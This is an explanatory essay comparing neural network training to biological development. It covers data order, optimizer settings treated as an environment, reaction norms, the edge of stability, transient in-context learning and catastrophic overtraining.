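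The team also ran a control with the same degradations in shuffled order. The network trained in the human order relied more on shape, especially in the middle and later parts of training. This is good evidence that order contributed, although the degradations themselves may account for much of the gain.

A simpler experiment suggests that they can. Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, blurred a network's images heavily at first and then reduced the blur, while continuing to mix in some blurred images. They tested it on clean photographs and on photographs with corruptions such as noise or fog:

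| Training images | Error on corrupted photographs | Error on clean photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | 24.60% | 5.43% |
| Heavy blur first, then less | 17.58% | 6.63% |
| 20% blurred images throughout | 18.02% | 6.18% |

Raj and colleagues credit the improvement to the early period of poor vision. But mixing in blurred images throughout training achieved 6.58 of the 7.02 points of improvement, and the two schedules did not contain exactly the same blur. Going from sharp to blurred images instead raised the error on corrupted photographs to 35.98%. That schedule spent 160 passes at the heaviest blur, compared with 13 in the original, so it added much more blur as well as reversing the order.

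### Traces of a forgotten language

Some children who are adopted abroad lose their first language but later relearn its sounds unusually quickly. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (*Lost but not erased*, 2026) looked for the same effect in speech recognition models. In one experiment, they trained models on German for 8,400 steps and then switched abruptly to French. Within 4,000 steps of French, accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, about the same as when the team replaced the German audio with scrambled input. With the same total number of steps, these models reached 93.6% accuracy on French, compared with 93.7% for models trained only on French.

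The German training still had an effect. When the team retrained the models on German, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only models, and in 12.8% fewer than models that had started with English. The traces of German were mostly in the first 4 of the 12 layers that process sound. Exchanging these layers between the two kinds of model reduced the advantage more than exchanging later ones. The team did not lower the learning rate late in training, so smaller updates can't explain why the traces survived.

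In the one-weight example, a long second phase leaves almost nothing of the first. A network with millions of weights has more room, and training on French probably leaves some of the weight patterns useful for German intact. But the experiment does not show that German had to come first, because the models that relearned it faster had trained on German and the others had not. To isolate the effect of order, the team would have to train other models on the same amount of German later in the run, or mixed in with the French.

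### Steering structure by choosing data

Changing which data a network learns from can have a much larger effect than changing their order. *Patterning* tests this in the small language models that form the rainbow serpent, by changing how much the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit count towards the loss. When these tokens counted for nothing, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. When they counted four times as much as usual, the heads formed earlier, and models often had three of them instead of one or two.

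The experimenters also broke up the spacing fin by replacing long runs of spaces in the training text with single spaces, and they produced a similar fin for brackets by adding long runs of closing curly brackets. They had predicted each change before training the new model.

Another test used strings of parentheses. A network could classify every training example correctly either by checking that the parentheses were properly nested or by counting them. The two rules disagree on the string "))((", which has as many opening as closing parentheses but is not properly nested. With the original data, networks that differed only in their seed and data order learned different rules. The experimenters then added examples chosen to make nesting a more complex solution, as measured by the local learning coefficient, an estimate of effective complexity. All 100 new networks learned to count, whatever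 their seed or data order.

A second set of added examples shifted networks towards nesting, as intended. The experimenters had meant to cause this shift by making counting more complex, but the examples caused it by making nesting simpler. Experimenters can therefore use the method to predict which way training will go even when their explanation is partly wrong.

*Patterning* compares these interventions to morphogens because a small chemical change at the right time can alter a cell's fate. The experiments support the idea that a targeted change can alter the outcome, but they do not test timing, because each change to the data was in place from the start of training. The signal also has a different source, since cells in the embryo release morphogens, while experimenters outside the network selected the data.

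### Networks that generate their own data

Reinforcement learning makes the contrast less sharp. In this kind of training, a network learns by trial and error from a reward, and its actions affect what it encounters. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, write the probability of a sequence of observations and actions, τ, as

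$$q_w(\tau) = q_{\text{env}}(\tau)\prod_t \pi_w(a_t \mid o_{t-1})$$

The first factor comes from the environment. The second is the probability that a network with weights *w* takes each action *a* given the preceding observation *o*. Training changes the weights, so it also changes the future data.

The environment still constrains what the network can find. Elliott and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese on a grid, and put the cheese in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes. The agent first learned to drift up and left, then to head reliably for that corner, and only later to go straight to the cheese wherever it was. The agent's movements produced its experience, but the corner was worth visiting because the researchers often put the cheese there.

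Language models can also train on their own answers, usually after engineers have kept the good ones or given each a reward. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, the average update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(\tau)\,\nabla \log q_w(\tau)\big]$$

where *r* is the reward. If every answer gets the same reward, this average is zero. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3, and a single weight controls the balance between them. Training on a "yes" pushes the weight up by 0.3 units, and training on a "no" pushes it down by 0.7. On average, 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. Chance can still make the model drift, but any consistent direction has to come from the reward or from the choice of which answers to keep. The model supplies the candidates, and engineers usually supply the criterion.

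Reinforcement learning restores part of the comparison with animals. An agent's actions change what it observes, as the walking kitten's movements did, while a network trained on a fixed dataset is more like the kitten in the gondola. But engineers supply the agent's reward, whereas a kitten's hunger and curiosity come from the body and brain it developed.

It supports the comparison with embryos less well, because the pouch that triggers the lens does not explore an environment or collect a reward. A closer match would be a training run in which the formation of one circuit triggers the supply of data needed for the next. *Patterning* proposes something like this as future work, with data that change as structure emerges. Even then, a separate program would have to detect the circuit and choose the data, whereas in an embryo the newly formed tissue sends the signal itself.

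## Whether optimizer settings are an environment

Engineers who keep the architecture and training data fixed can still produce a different network by changing the learning rate, batch size, weight decay or optimizer. Biologists usually count a factor that changes an organism without changing its genes as part of the environment, so optimizer settings might count as part of a network's environment.

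### Turtles and temperature

An organism's environment is everything outside it that affects how it develops and lives, such as food, light, temperature and other organisms. In some turtles, the temperature of the egg determines sex. *Responsiveness to cold snaps by turtle embryos depends on exposure timing* (Warren, Breitenbach et al., 2025) reports that red-eared slider eggs produce almost only males at an average of 26°C and almost only females at 31°C. In a cool egg, an enzyme appears to remove chemical marks that hold back a gene called *Dmrt1*, which then helps testes start to develop. Within a day of warming, the gene for this enzyme becomes much less active.

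A reaction norm is the range of forms that one genotype produces across different environments. Voelkl and Würbel (2021), in *A reaction norm perspective on reproducibility*, write it as a function:

$$E(y \mid x) = h(x)$$

Here *x* is an environmental variable, such as temperature, and *y* is a trait. The function gives the expected value of the trait because individuals with the same genes still differ in the same environment. Biologists measure a reaction norm by systematically changing one environmental variable. For the slider, the expected share of males falls from about 1 at 26°C to about 0 at 31°C. The eggs are not genetically identical, so this is an average over many genotypes.

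A researcher could draw the same kind of graph for a neural network, with architecture in place of genotype and learning rate in place of temperature. The trait could be the error on new data, averaged over several random seeds.

### How the learning rate limits curvature

Suppose that a network has one weight and the loss is ½λ*w*², where λ is the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. The gradient is λ*w*, so each training step gives

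$$w_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w_{\text{old}}$$

The weight approaches the minimum at zero only if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1. This requires

$$\eta < \frac{2}{\lambda}$$

With a curvature of 50, the learning rate must be below 0.04 for the weight to converge. At a rate of 0.03, a weight that starts at 1 moves to −0.5 and then to 0.25, approaching the minimum at 0. At 0.05, it moves to −1.5 and then to 2.25, getting further from the minimum each time. The earlier loss (*w* − 3)² has a curvature of 2 and therefore a limit of 1, which is why a learning rate of 1 made its weight alternate between 0 and 6 forever.

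Suppose the loss has two equally deep valleys, with curvatures of 10 and 50. At a learning rate of 0.03, the weight can settle in either. If the engineer raises the rate to 0.05, the highest stable curvature is 40, so the weight can no longer settle in the sharper valley, even though the loss hasn't changed.

In a network with many weights, the curvature of the loss depends on the direction, and the highest curvature is called the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) describes how the loss then goes up and down over short periods but keeps falling over longer ones. Cohen and colleagues called this the edge of stability. A weight on a simple quadratic would diverge if the curvature exceeded 2/η, but a network's curvature changes as its weights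 move, and the oscillation pushes the weights back towards less sharp regions.

According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), the noise from small batches typically keeps sharpness below 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so training with small batches tends to find flatter solutions than training on all the data at once.

This limit affects which examples a network learns. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained a small network to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 photographs. The learning rate was 0.01, so the limit on sharpness was 200. When a run reached that limit, they continued training from the same weights, once at the original rate and once at half that rate, which raised the limit to 400. They compared the two at equal values of learning rate times number of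 steps, to compensate for the slower run's lower rate.

With the higher rate, the network was faster to learn mislabeled images and images that the team had altered to be unlike the rest of their class. With the lower rate, it made faster progress on typical images and on those near the boundary between the classes. The pattern also appeared with other architectures and optimizers, but it weakened as the number of classes grew.

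### How Adam and weight decay favour different solutions

Plain gradient descent multiplies every weight's gradient by the same learning rate. Adam also divides by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

Here *m* is a running average of the gradient, *v* is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two weights have steady gradients of 10 and 0.1, plain gradient descent moves the first 100 times as far as the second, while Adam moves both by about η.

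The choice of optimizer can change what a model learns. Suppose a classifier has two weights that start at zero. It outputs "yes" when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is positive and "no" when it is negative. Its training data are the input (2, 1), labelled "yes", and the input (−2, −1), labelled "no". The gradient for *w*₁ is always twice the gradient for *w*₂, so plain gradient descent produces weights in the ratio 2 to 1, while Adam makes them equal. Both versions classify the training data perfectly, but they give different outputs for the new input (1, −1.5). The sum is 0.5 with weights of 2 and 1, which gives "yes", and −0.5 with weights of 1 and 1, which gives "no".

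*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends this kind of result to a broad class of networks. Under certain conditions, gradient descent, Adam and Muon all tend towards solutions with a wide margin between categories, but each optimizer's margin is relative to a different measure of the weights' size.

Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix instead of as separate numbers. A gradient matrix combines several patterns of change with different strengths, and Muon makes all the strengths equal. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) finds that plain gradient descent learns features one by one, strongest first, whereas Muon learns them all at the same rate. This isn't always an advantage, because some features are spurious, meaning they only happen to accompany the right answer in the training data. An optimizer that starts with simple solutions can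 do better on such data.

In plain gradient descent, weight decay has the same effect as adding to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Suppose that two inputs are always equal in the training data, and that any two weights adding up to 2 give the right output. The squares of 2 and 0 sum to 4, while the squares of 1 and 1 sum to 2, so weight decay favours equal weights. The two solutions give different outputs only when the inputs differ. In experiments by Bali and colleagues, weight decay also made attention heads more alike across seeds.

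### Equal error, different networks

*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that engineers should choose optimizers for the kind of solution they produce, not only for their speed. The researchers trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a standard set of handwritten digits, one after another. They compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how a change to one weight affects the gradients of others. They tuned each optimizer separately and ran ten trials, starting all three from the same weights in each trial.

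The networks trained with Shampoo ended with the lowest average error across the three tasks because they forgot less of the earlier ones. Their internal representations also occupied fewer dimensions. In another test, networks learned the digits two at a time. Those trained with Adam ended up accurate only on the last pair, while those trained with Shampoo kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not prevent the forgetting. Pascanu and colleagues think Shampoo makes fewer wasteful movements and so leaves more room for later tasks, but they present the experiments as illustrations of their position, not a full test of this explanation.

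In a larger comparison, *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon to forecast how much large American companies' share prices would vary the next day. They trained each of the 12 combinations with 13 seeds and used a test set of 564,795 observations. Of the 66 pairs of combinations, 59 showed no statistically detectable difference in average error.

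The team then gave the optimizers the same starting weights and data order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the predictions of networks trained with different optimizers were 1.3 to 7.8 times as far apart as those from repeated runs of either optimizer. Predictions typically differed by 5% to 17% of the usual forecast error, while the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7%. The differences in predictions affected trading when the team used the forecasts to choose shares. Two portfolios with nearly equal returns for their risk replaced 16.3% and 10.5% of their holdings a day.

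Share prices are unusually likely to show this effect. Simple linear models did about as well as the neural networks, so different functions fit the data about equally well, and the optimizer had more influence on which one a network learned. On tasks with less noise, networks trained with different optimizers may have to learn more similar functions to reach the same error.

A lower learning rate can also seem to change what a network learns when it has only changed how far training has progressed. In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these effects by comparing networks at the same training loss. They used an artificial task with common, useful inputs and rare, noisy ones, and measured how much the optimizer amplified the gradients of the noisy inputs relative to the useful ones. They also varied the power of *v* by which Adam divides, from 0 (no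 rescaling) to the usual ½.

| Setting | Range tested | Loss that 95% of new examples stay below | Relative amplification of noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00003 to 0.0003 | 1.01 to 1.03 | 2.55 to 2.62 |
| Batch size | 32 to 512 | About 1.01 | 2.40 to 3.19 |
| Power of *v* | 0 to ½ | About 0.90 | 1.00 to 5.09 |

The learning rate made almost no difference when networks were compared at the same training loss, though it seemed to matter a great deal when they were compared after the same number of passes through the data. Adam's rescaling still changed the internal updates fivefold. These learning rates may have been too low for the stability limit to matter. In the experiment with cars and trucks, a lower learning rate sped up learning on some images and slowed it on others, which is hard to explain as a difference in overall progress.

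Optimizer settings affect more than the speed of training, although the learning rate's effect is easy to overstate. The case for calling them an environment rests on evidence of these other effects and is reasonable but limited.

### Whether a setting acts from outside

One objection to treating optimizer settings as an environment is that they are part of the process of development itself. The learning rate is a number in the update rule, so it seems more like the chemistry inside an egg than the weather outside it. But Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Estrogen receptor and temperature independently influence sex determination in the red-eared slider*, showed that chemistry and temperature can have similar effects. Oestrogen gave turtle embryos typical female gonads even at the temperature that normally produces males.

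But temperature also works by changing chemistry, and it can determine sex because it speeds up some reactions more than others. *Theoretical studies of diverse sexual patterns in marine animals* describes a model by Yamaguchi and Iwasa in which an enzyme turns the male hormone testosterone into the female hormone oestradiol. In a simplified version, oestradiol forms from testosterone at a rate *b* and breaks down at a rate *d*, and the ratio of oestradiol to testosterone settles at *b*/*d*. If warming doubles both rates, the egg reaches the same ratio sooner. If warming triples *b* and doubles *d*, the ratio rises by half.

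This matches training more closely than the objection suggests. A learning rate multiplies every weight's step by the same number, and its effect mostly vanished in comparisons at equal training loss. Adam rescales the steps relative to each other, and its effect remained. The match is imperfect because training proceeds in discrete steps, so even a uniform speed-up can cross the stability limit.

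A better objection is that nothing has shaped a network's response to a high learning rate to suit the conditions the network will later meet, although its architecture affects that response. Evolution has shaped some animals' responses to temperature in this way. The Atlantic silverside, a fish, produces females in cold water and males in warm water. Water is cold early in the summer, when the young have longer to grow, and the extra growth benefits females more. Voelkl and Würbel note that biologists can treat the reaction norm, the pattern of response itself, as the trait that evolved.

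Settings also carry no information about those conditions. You can't tell from a learning rate of 0.01 whether the network will have to recognise trucks or tumours. Settings differ from the silverside's water in this respect, but that doesn't exclude them from the environment. *Combining information from parental and personal experiences* distinguishes experiences that only inform an animal, such as the smell of a predator, from those that act directly on its body. Rearing temperature acts directly on the body, whether or not it also predicts later temperatures. Biologists have not settled why temperature determines sex in so many reptiles, as *Effects of global warming on species with temperature‐dependent sex determination* explains.

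Tuning optimizer settings resembles breeding in that successful settings pass to the next project along with the code. Engineers also choose settings for the outcome they want. Cortesi and colleagues, for instance, chose the learning rate and weight decay for each combination by its error on held-out data. But choosing a setting for its outcome doesn't make it genetic, since a turtle farmer can choose an incubator's temperature for the same reason and temperature isn't a gene. The closest thing in training to a genome is the architecture together with the training code, which contains the update rule. It is inconsistent to put the optimizer in the genome for one argument and in the environment for another.

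Pascanu and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the line between settings and network is firm. Suppose that an engineer replaces a positive weight θ with φ² and trains φ by plain gradient descent. If *g* is the gradient for θ, then φ changes by −2ηφ*g*. For small steps, θ therefore changes by about

$$2\varphi \times (-2\eta\varphi g) = -4\eta\theta g$$

The engineer could get nearly the same result by keeping θ and using an optimizer that multiplies each gradient by 4θ. Either way, weights near zero hardly move, which encourages a solution in which only a few weights are large. One version changes the network's formula and the other changes the optimizer, so a biologist looking for genotype and environment would have to classify the same training process in two ways.

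Training data are more like an environment than optimizer settings are. They come from outside the network, they usually resemble the inputs it will receive in use, and they largely determine which task the same code learns. Changing the optimizer doesn't give a network information that is absent from its data.

### What a reaction norm predicts

A defender of the comparison can reply that a reaction norm needs only an outside variable that the researcher controls, regardless of who chose it or whether it carries information. By this definition, a graph of error against learning rate is a reaction norm. But machine learning researchers already make such graphs and call them hyperparameter sweeps, so the new name adds nothing unless biology helps predict their shape.

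Biologists are particularly interested in reaction norms that cross. In *Why does the magnitude of genotype‐by‐environment interaction vary?*, Saltz, Bell and colleagues (2018) define a genotype-by-environment interaction as occurring when the reaction norms of at least two genotypes are not parallel. If the norms cross, the genotype that does better in one environment does worse in another. The equivalent in neural networks would be if the ranking of architectures reversed when the optimizer changed.

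The share-price experiment contains an example. The figures below are average errors, scaled so that lower is better, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Optimizer | Basic network | Convolutional network | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.5752 ± 0.0012 | 0.5747 ± 0.0015 | Convolutional, barely |
| Muon | 0.5770 ± 0.0002 | 0.5758 ± 0.0007 | Convolutional |
| SGD | 0.5781 ± 0.0040 | 0.5905 ± 0.0147 | Basic |

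The reversal is suggestive, but the convolutional network's results with SGD varied a lot between seeds. Which optimizer led to the least trading also depended on the architecture. It was SGD for two of the architectures and Muon for the basic network.

Even without biology, engineers had reason to expect an optimizer to work better on some models than on others. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes SGD in its comparison of optimizers on image classifiers but leaves it out for language models, because earlier work had shown that it trains them poorly. Statisticians call this pattern an interaction. Saltz and colleagues warn that an interaction is only a statistic and doesn't explain how or why genotypes respond differently. The concept gives researchers a reason to look for reversals in how architectures rank, but no way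 to predict which ones will switch.

A more specific prediction follows from the stability limit. If the learning rate is holding the curvature down, cutting it should let the curvature rise, whereas the curvature should stay the same if the network has settled at a minimum. Cortesi and colleagues cut the rate tenfold for a basic network trained with SGD, and the sharpness rose from about 29 to 85 while the loss kept falling. The results were less clear for networks trained with Adam and Muon. The prediction came from the mathematics of gradient descent, not from reaction norms.

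Biology offers one idea that goes further than an ordinary sweep. Saltz and colleagues describe genotypes that respond alike in the environments their population usually meets but differently in new ones, because selection has never acted on the difference. If the research field selects architectures in a similar way, those that perform equally well under customary settings should perform differently under settings that nobody used while developing them. The table doesn't test this, since convolutional networks became popular with SGD and still did worst with it. A proper test would also have to rule out the possibility that unfamiliar settings are often just bad ones and some architectures tolerate bad settings better than others.

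## Training has no fixed endpoint

When training ends also depends partly on the optimizer settings. Most learning rate schedules lower the rate towards zero over a number of steps that an engineer chooses in advance. Nobody has to choose how long an animal's development lasts. A child's long bones, for example, grow at plates of cartilage near their ends. During puberty, the child's hormones cause bone to replace these plates, which ends growth in height.

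Embryos can also reach their usual form from an unusual start. In 1891 the biologist Hans Driesch shook two-cell sea urchin embryos apart, and surviving cells developed into small but complete larvae. This showed that each cell could form more than its own half of the body. Biologists call this ability regulation. It has limits, and by the eight-cell stage the top and bottom halves of the embryo no longer both form normal larvae when separated.

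### Four things that could stop

Training could come to an end in at least four senses.

| What could stop | How to check | Nearest equivalent in an animal |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of the weights | Compare the weights at two checkpoints | Replacement of cells and molecules |
| Change in the function | Compare outputs for the same inputs | Change in what the organs do |
| Change in internal structure | Compare the jobs that parts do, such as attention heads | Change in anatomy |
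| Fall in the loss | Measure the loss at two checkpoints | None, as an embryo has no score |

A network's weights, outputs and loss don't always stop changing at the same time. A network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn computes the same function with weights of 1 and 3 as with weights of 3 and 1, so its weights can change while its outputs stay the same. The loss can also stay level while a network starts getting some examples right and others wrong. An adult human replaces most red blood cells about every four months and is still an adult, so changing weights alone would not show that a network lacks an adult form.

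### Why no step is the last

Suppose the excess loss, the gap between the current loss and the lowest value it could approach, is proportional to *n*^(−0.3), where *n* is the number of steps. Ten times as many steps then cut the excess about in half, because 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5. If the excess is 0.8 after 1,000 steps, it is about 0.4 after 10,000, 0.2 after 100,000 and 0.1 after a million. Each halving takes ten times as many steps as the last, but every step still lowers the loss slightly.

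An engineer therefore stops when more training is no longer worth its price. If the excess loss is *An*^(−0.3) and each step costs *p* in the same units, the sum of loss and cost is lowest at

$$n^* = \left(\frac{0.3A}{p}\right)^{1/1.3}$$

Halving the price of a training step makes the best run about 1.7 times as long, even though the network and its data are the same.

Lowering the learning rate to zero brings the weights to rest, but not necessarily at a minimum of the loss. For example, a single weight *w* with the loss ½*w*² has its lowest loss at zero. If the weight starts at 1 and the learning rate starts at 0.1 and halves after every step, the weight stops at about 0.81. Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022) warn in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* that a rapidly vanishing learning rate can force convergence to arbitrary points, regardless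 of the loss.

A standard training schedule is external to the network because it ends the run after a set number of steps, even if the network has learned nothing, whereas the hormones that close a child's growth plates come from the growing body. Genes also help to time the end of a child's growth, and the schedule is similar in that it is part of the training code, the closest thing a network has to a genome.

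### Weights that keep moving

In large networks, the weights can keep moving long after the loss has settled. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for 300 passes at a constant learning rate. The loss did not clearly improve after about 50 passes, but the gradient did not shrink towards zero, so each update still moved the weights. The gradient's estimated size fell from 2.68 to about 0.70 as the team used more images, then levelled off, so small samples explained only part of it.

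They found the same pattern in a language model. The gradient did go to zero on CIFAR-10, a set of smaller photographs that a network can fit almost perfectly.

A weight that alternates between 0 and 6 on the toy loss (*w* − 3)² keeps changing while the loss stays at 9. Zhang and colleagues suggest that large networks behave similarly, with the average loss settling while the weights keep changing.

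Later work suggests that the gradient is an even less reliable sign that training is over. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods* reports that gradients hardly shrank in GPT-2 and grew in a network trained on ImageNet while both networks were still improving.

A small gradient may be the wrong test of convergence, according to *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024). In a language model with 120 million weights, the gradient more than doubled towards the end of a 200-billion-token training run.

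Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, traced that increase to the schedule. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale their input to a standard size, so doubling the weights just before such a layer doesn't change its output. The gradient is then at right angles to those weights, and each update makes them slightly longer, while weight decay makes them shorter. The two effects balance when

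$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert}{\lVert w \rVert} = \sqrt{\frac{2\lambda}{\eta}}$$

where *g* is the gradient, λ is the weight decay and η is the learning rate. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter doubles this ratio. When Defazio adjusted the weight decay to compensate, most of the increase disappeared.

A network's performance can settle while its weights keep changing. Chandramoorthy and colleagues trained four image classifiers from different starting weights at a constant learning rate. The weights followed very different paths, but test accuracy settled into the same range in all four. Accuracy is an average over all the test images, though, so predictions for individual images can vary a lot while it stays level.

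### Abilities that appear and then fade

A network's internal structure can change long after it seems settled. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the input, can fade while the training loss is still falling. Researchers had previously assumed that this ability would persist once it formed.

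Their networks saw eight handwritten characters with labels, then had to label a ninth. During training, each kind of character always had the same label, so a network could either copy the label of a matching example or memorise which label went with which character. To tell which a network was doing, the team tested it with new labels, so that only copying would give the right answer. Accuracy on this test rose and later fell. Earlier researchers had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak, while most of the new runs lasted 50 million.

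Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied a smaller, two-layer network in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* and found what replaced in-context learning. The final network still attended to the labels in its input, but it output the one it had memorised for the character, even if that label now stood next to a different character. The attention heads in the first layer had stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own position instead, while those in the second layer had hardly changed. When the team put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, they behaved almost as before, which confirmed how little that layer had changed.

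A general strategy may give way to a specialised one because the balance between accuracy and simplicity shifts. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, draw on singular learning theory, in which the cost of a solution is roughly

$$nL + \lambda \ln n$$

Here *n* is the number of examples, *L* is the loss, and λ is now the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. Suppose a general solution has a loss of 0.10 and a complexity of 20, and a specialised one has a loss of 0.05 and a complexity of 60. With 1,000 examples, the formula gives about 238 for the general solution and 464 for the specialised one, so the general solution is preferred because its value is lower. With 10,000, it gives about 1,184 and 1,053, and the preference reverses. The formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner. Applying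 it to the course of a training run is an extrapolation, which the team supported by measuring the complexity of both kinds of solution.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that fading occurs when the training tasks are moderately diverse, while networks trained on highly diverse tasks often keep the general solution. This may help explain why large language models, which train on extremely varied text, still learn in context after trillions of tokens. Strong enough regularisation, which penalises large weights, also seemed to prevent fading in the 2023 experiments.

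### When more training makes a model harder to change

Plasticity is a network's capacity to keep changing usefully in response to new data. In continual learning, where a network trains on one task after another, plasticity can decline until the network learns new tasks badly. This decline differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which the network loses old skills, and from lasting harm due to an early deficit. Inactive units are one suspected cause of the decline. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input is negative for every example, its gradient is also zero, and training can no longer adjust the weights that feed it. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies from earlier work, including resetting the less useful weights during training.

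Language models can have a related problem, in which longer pretraining makes them worse after fine-tuning. Engineers usually pretrain a model on a huge amount of general text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a model with about 1 billion weights, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on science questions, roughly level with a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. They call this catastrophic overtraining.

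A version of the model with 7 billion weights showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but larger models may still decline with more training. The small model's decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, and if the threshold depends on tokens per weight, the 7-billion-weight model would reach it only at about 17.5 trillion.

Springer and colleagues also analysed a simple network with two layers, which learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But it also gives random disturbances of the weights something new to damage, because each layer multiplies the noise in the other. This adds *c*σ to the loss after a disturbance, where *c* depends on the size of the network and of the noise. With *c* = 0.5, the sums are:

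| Strength of the new feature | Gain from learning it | Extra damage from noise | Net change in loss after the disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.20 | +0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.10 | +0.06 |

Without noise, learning all four features is best. With noise, it is better to stop after two.

The real cause may be the falling learning rate rather than the number of tokens. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue that lowering the rate lets the model move into sharper regions of the loss. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate fell. Forgetting during fine-tuning jumped at the same point, though they acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Springer and colleagues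 had trained small models for 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run, and the longer runs still produced more fragile models. So whether the rate decays can't be the whole explanation, although longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates.

*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) tested the schedule by leaving out the decay. The table compares the resulting models with the best result from any schedule with decay.

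| Model trained without decay | Loss after pretraining | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 0.071 higher | 0.3 points higher |
| 8 billion weights | 0.127 higher | 1.1 points higher |
| 1 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens | 0.048 higher | 0.7 points higher |

The gains are small, but each time the model that looked less finished was the better starting point. Weight decay can have a similar effect. For one model with 1 billion weights, Han and colleagues got the lowest pretraining loss with a weight decay of 0.6 but the best results after fine-tuning with 1.0.

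Whether a checkpoint has had too much training depends partly on how engineers then fine-tune it. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that overtraining does less harm when the switch to fine-tuning is gradual or when the fine-tuning data includes some pretraining text.

### Copies, branches and mergers

The overtraining experiments were possible because a checkpoint is a file. An engineer can copy it, return to it after a failed run, or train several copies towards different goals. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models from OLMo-1B's checkpoint at 2.3 trillion tokens, although OLMo-1B's own training had continued past that point.

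Some organisms come close to parts of this. A gardener can grow a new tree from a cutting, and the jellyfish *Turritopsis dohrnii* can turn from an adult back into a polyp, an earlier stage of its life. Biologists can combine two early mouse embryos into one mouse. But no animal can return to the exact state it was in a week ago, without anything it has learned since. A surgeon also can't give a young animal the heart it will have as an adult, but Singh and colleagues did roughly the equivalent with a network when they put the second layer from late in training into an early checkpoint.

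Engineers can also merge models by averaging their weights, though this doesn't always work. Suppose the network with two weights should multiply its input by 3. Weights of 1 and 3 work perfectly, as do 3 and 1, but their average, 2 and 2, multiplies the input by 4. Researchers call such a rise in loss between two solutions a barrier. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) describes fine-tuning language models from several checkpoints and slightly disturbing the process. Earlier disturbances led to larger barriers than later disturbances did, and longer pretraining sometimes made the models less stable. Two copies of one checkpoint can therefore soon become too different to merge by averaging.

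### Trees, tadpoles and old age

Many trees and fish also grow throughout life, so maturity can't be defined by an end to growth. Biologists call a trout mature when it can breed, even if it is still getting bigger. The trout continues to age after that, but ageing doesn't turn it into another form that all trout share.

Metamorphosis is a better objection. A tadpole is a working animal, and someone who had watched only tadpoles might think they were the final form. Researchers similarly mistook in-context learning for a final state when their training runs were too short. But a biologist who has seen one tadpole become a frog knows what to expect of the next. In a network, whether one strategy replaces another depends on the diversity of the data, the regularisation and the length of the run, all of which engineers can change.

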